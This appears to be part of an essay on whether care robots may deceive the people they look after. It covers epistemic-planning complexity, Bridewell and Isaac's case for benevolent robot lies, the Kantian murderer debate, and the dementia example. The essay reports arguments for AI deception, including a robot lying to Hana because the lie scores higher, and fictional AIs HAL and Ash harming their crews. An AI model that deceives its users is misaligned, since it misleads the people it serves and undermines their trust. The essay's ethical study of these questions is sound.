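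Without a limit on the plan's length, the problem may have no general solution. In epistemic planning, a program looks for a sequence of actions that will achieve a goal such as "Hana believes that the medicine is upstairs". *A Gentle Introduction to Epistemic Planning* (2017) reports that with as few as two agents, even if the actions change only what people believe, whether such a sequence exists is undecidable, meaning that no program can answer correctly in every case.

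Researchers have therefore looked for restricted versions that a computer can solve. Much depends on the preconditions, which determine when an action is possible:

- If preconditions mention only plain facts, such as whether the drawer is open, the problem is decidable. The known upper limit on the running time is a tower of exponentials, which gets taller as the goal contains more layers of belief.
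- If the actions also change only beliefs, the problem is PSPACE-complete. A computer needs only a moderate amount of memory, but it may need an impractically long time.
- With only certain kinds of action, such as public and private announcements, the problem is NP-complete. Plans may still be hard to find in the worst case, but they are easy to verify.

Preconditions about beliefs are much harder to handle. *A Semantic Approach to Decidability in Epistemic Planning* (2023) lists planning as undecidable when preconditions can contain a belief about a belief, even if the actions change only beliefs. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) settled an open question by proving that planning is also undecidable when preconditions have only a single layer of belief. The sincerity rule "say p only if you believe p" has one layer, and the precondition of FIPA's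 inform has two.

These proofs cover planners that can combine many kinds of actions, including ones that some people only partly observe, in plans of any length. They don't show that a care robot with a few dozen remarks and a limit of five turns will get stuck while planning. *Designing Artificial Reasoners for Communication* (Lorini, 2024) reports a more encouraging result for one machine talking to one person. In a suitably simple logic of beliefs and desires, planning what to say is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, one level above NP. Engineers can tackle such problems with SAT solvers, widely used programs that search for a way to make a logical formula true. Lorini thinks it is harder to find out what the person believes when she hasn't said so.

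The check also gets harder with more people. In an experiment in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the number of records needed to track what every agent believes about every other agent's beliefs grew with the square of the number of agents. At that rate, a care home with 40 residents would need about 1,600 records, compared with a handful for Hana and one nurse.

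*Recognizing Deception* (Bridewell and Isaac, 2011) describes a program that saves work by assuming that other people share its beliefs and recording only the exceptions, as they come up in conversation. For example, a doctor and her patient both believe that he is ill, so the program stores that once, but it notes separately that he thinks he has flu and she thinks he has a cold. This shortcut is risky for Hana's robot. The robot knows that the medicine is upstairs, so it would assume that Hana knows too, and (b) would pass as harmless. It would be safer for the robot to assume that she doesn't know about anything that happened while she was out of the room.

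Checking sentences one at a time takes little computation, but it misses a scheme like that of Melanie, the swindler whose every act is helpful. If the robot plans five remarks ahead, it should check all five together. That adds little work, because checking one chosen plan is far easier than searching through millions to find it.

### Ulterior motives and kind lies

Lorini suggests building a ban on deception into the planner, which would pursue its goals while complying with its norms as far as possible. This wording leaves room for exceptions to the ban, and some researchers think a good robot needs such exceptions.

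In a 2017 interview with Gizmodo, Bridewell, a computer scientist, and Isaac, a philosopher, argued that if robots are to work closely with people as nurses, guides and teammates, they will need to deceive in some of the ways people do. Much ordinary deception, they pointed out, does some social good. People praise a colleague's haircut whatever they think of it, and feign interest in a team because someone they like supports it. Engineers on *Star Trek* triple their estimates of repair times, which protects everyone's plans from small delays.

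Isaac uses HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, as a warning. HAL has to keep the purpose of its mission secret from the crew, and it starts killing them. Isaac attributes the killings to HAL's makers giving it a secret without teaching it how to lie. But they could have let it say that it had orders not to discuss the mission, a reply much like FIPA's "refuse".

In *Reasoning About Deceit*, Bridewell and Isaac also offer ulterior motives as an alternative to the intention to deceive. They treat the standing norms of conversation, such as being truthful, polite, brief and relevant, as a ranked list of goals that a speaker satisfies as well as he can. An ulterior motive is some other goal that the speaker ranks above these norms, as when a car salesman puts selling the car above being truthful. A friend who says "You're the best!" about someone's poor singing has no ulterior motive,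 because he has only put one norm, politeness, above another, truthfulness.

Isaac and Bridewell (2014), in *Mindreading Deception in Dialog*, use ulterior motives to sort statements that a listener disagrees with:

| What the speaker believes | With an ulterior motive | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| The statement is false | Lying | Misspeaking |
| Nothing either way | Bullshit | Ignorance |
| The statement is true | Paltering | Honest mistake, if the listener is right |

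The check is meant for a listener who has to decide how to respond, perhaps by educating someone who is mistaken or by finding out what a liar wants. A robot could apply it to itself more easily, since it can read its own list of goals.

But the ranking doesn't separate (b) from (c). Both replies are true, and the robot chooses each one to keep Hana off the stairs, a goal it may rank above truthfulness. They differ in whether the plan needs her to believe something false, which step 4 checks. What counts as a standing norm also matters. If a manufacturer listed "keep the user safe" among the norms, even (a) would be merely a conflict between norms, like the friend's compliment.

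A robot can often be kind without lying. Danaher repeats Isaac and Bridewell's example of someone who is asked about a friend's poem and replies, "You must have put a lot of work into it." The same remark from a robot would pass the check if the robot meant the friend to feel that someone had noticed her effort, but not if it meant her to think that it admired the poem.

### The murderer's question

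Isaac's strongest example is a murderer who demands that a robot tell him where his intended victim is. The robot might send him the wrong way if it can lie, but otherwise it can only stay silent.

According to Timmermann (2025), in *Bidding farewell to Kant's 'murderer at the door'*, Augustine gave the example a definite form, and by the 1790s it was as familiar as trolley problems are today. The French writer Benjamin Constant used it against an unconditional duty to tell the truth. He argued that duties correspond to rights, and that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others.

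In *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797), Kant replied that a person who can't avoid answering must answer truthfully, whoever is asking. A lie may not wrong the murderer, he argued, but it wrongs humanity in general because it helps to make statements untrustworthy, and contracts depend on people trusting them. He added that a liar is responsible for whatever follows. Suppose you say that your friend is out, and he has slipped out without your knowledge. The murderer leaves, meets him and kills him. If you had told the truth as you knew it, neighbours might have caught the murderer while he searched the house.

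Icard and colleagues use Sartre's "The Wall" to test both sides of the dispute. In the story, the prisoner Pablo Ibbieta tries to protect his comrade Ramón Gris. In their simplified version, Pablo tells two lies. He first says that Gris is in Madrid, which is false and protects Gris. Later he says that Gris is in the cemetery, which turns out to be true and gets Gris killed.

| Theory, as the framework models it | "Madrid" | "The cemetery" |
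|---|---|---|
| Kant: never lie | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Constant: you may lie to someone who doesn't deserve the truth | Permitted | Permitted |
| A variant: you may lie if the truth would have worse results | Permitted | Permitted |
| Choose what you expect to turn out best | Permitted | Permitted on its own, but not if Madrid also offers a chance to escape |
| Choose what actually turns out best | Permitted | Forbidden |

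Small changes to the story make the two versions of Constant's view disagree. If the questioner is a good friend of Pablo's who isn't a murderer by nature but has a private motive to kill Gris, he still has a right to the truth, so the version based on desert forbids lying to him. The version based on results permits the lie, and Kant's verdict stays the same.

The framework's version of Kant's view is stricter than Kant's own. Icard and colleagues add a duty not to enable killing, so Pablo may not tell the truth either. Kant held that someone who answers truthfully causes the resulting harm only by accident and does no wrong. The last row of the table can't guide a robot, because it depends on facts the speaker doesn't have. If engineers measured results by the care robot's score, the version based on results would permit the robot to choose reply (a), which scores 9.7, over (c), which scores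 7.5. The robot would then be lying to Hana to avoid a trip upstairs.

Few philosophers accept Kant's conclusion. Timmermann calls the argument about contracts woefully inadequate. Mertens (2016), in *On Kant's Duty to Speak the Truth*, says that the position can't be salvaged, though Kant's essay helps to explain why he considered truthfulness a strict legal duty. Korsgaard (1986), in *The right to lie*, tries to show that Kant's own theory permits the lie. As *Lying, Deception and Kant* summarises her argument, a murderer who hides his purpose assumes that the householder doesn't know it. He would therefore expect a truthful answer even if everyone lied to murderers, so the lie would still work as a universal practice. Timmermann objects to defences that rest on the murderer's deceit, because the murderer in the traditional story waves his sword about, and it would be odd if we were allowed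 to lie only to murderers who conceal their intentions.

Another suggestion, from the eighteenth-century theologian Johann David Michaelis, was to tell the murderer the truth because he will think it a lie. Kant's rule allows this double bluff, but the five-step check doesn't, because the bluff works only if the murderer ends up with a false belief.

### Whether to allow exceptions

Timmermann explains that Kant's householder can't stay silent when the murderer questions him, because the murderer will kill him too unless he says yes or no. A robot has less to fear from the murderer, so it can nearly always refuse to answer. Isaac replies that silence may not help the victim much, and he is right if the robot refuses only when Hana is at home, because the refusal then gives her away. The robot should refuse to tell any stranger whether she is in, even when she is out. It can also lock the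 door and call the police.

To make an exception for murderers, the robot would also have to recognise them. In Icard's program, the programmer supplies the fact that the man is a murderer. Suppose that one caller in 100,000 means to kill Hana, and that the robot identifies 99 per cent of such callers but wrongly suspects one harmless caller in a thousand. Only about 1 per cent of the people it lied to would then be murderers. If lying were the only way to save Hana, a hundred lies to harmless callers would arguably be justified, but refusing to answer protects her nearly as well and misleads none of them.

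Kant's worry about trust also applies more strongly to a robot than to a householder, because Hana will ask it questions every day and its makers may have sold the same model to thousands of others. Suppose her medicine is in the drawer on half of all days, and on 40 per cent of the other days the robot falsely says it is there, for her safety. If she knows this, she can be only about 71 per cent sure that "It is in the drawer" is true, so the lies make the robot's honest answers less useful too. Kant thought that a man who is asked whether he means to tell the truth, and wants to consider possible exceptions first, is already potentially a liar. A robot with a list of exceptions would be in that position whenever Hana asked if she could believe it.

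As a compromise, engineers could have the robot subtract a penalty from its score for each false belief it intends to cause. In the example with Hana's medicine, any penalty above 1.5 points makes the robot prefer (c) to (b). But if the cabinet were locked and (c) were impossible, (b) would beat silence by 4 points, so the penalty would have to exceed 4. If a fall mattered ten times as much, the penalty would have to exceed 40. A robot with a fixed penalty would therefore deceive people only when a lot was at stake. Supporters of benevolent lies might want that, but Hana could then trust the robot less on questions that matter a lot to her than on minor ones.

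For these reasons, a care robot should treat steps 2 and 4 as absolute when it talks to the person it looks after. No robot can avoid every misunderstanding, so it makes sense to weigh the harm of those that are only side effects. Hana could also agree in advance to exceptions, such as bluffing at cards or keeping a birthday surprise, and the robot would then deceive her only in those ways.

Not everyone would want such a strict robot. Danaher cites studies from 2015 and 2016 that found people give more weight to consequences when judging robots than when judging other people, and he suggests that they may even expect robots to lie for the greater good. A robot that never knowingly lies also wouldn't necessarily be a good one. Bridewell mentions Ash, the android in *Alien*, which tells the crew no lies about their mission but withholds its orders and treats them as expendable.

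The hardest case for an absolute rule against lying is Maria, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps asking when her dead husband will be home. She can't agree to exceptions in any lasting way, and refusing to answer could frighten her. The robot could say "You miss him. Tell me about him", which is sincere and may be enough. If she asks again, the robot may have no sincere answer that spares her pain. A robot that couldn't lie would then sometimes hurt her for no benefit she would remember.
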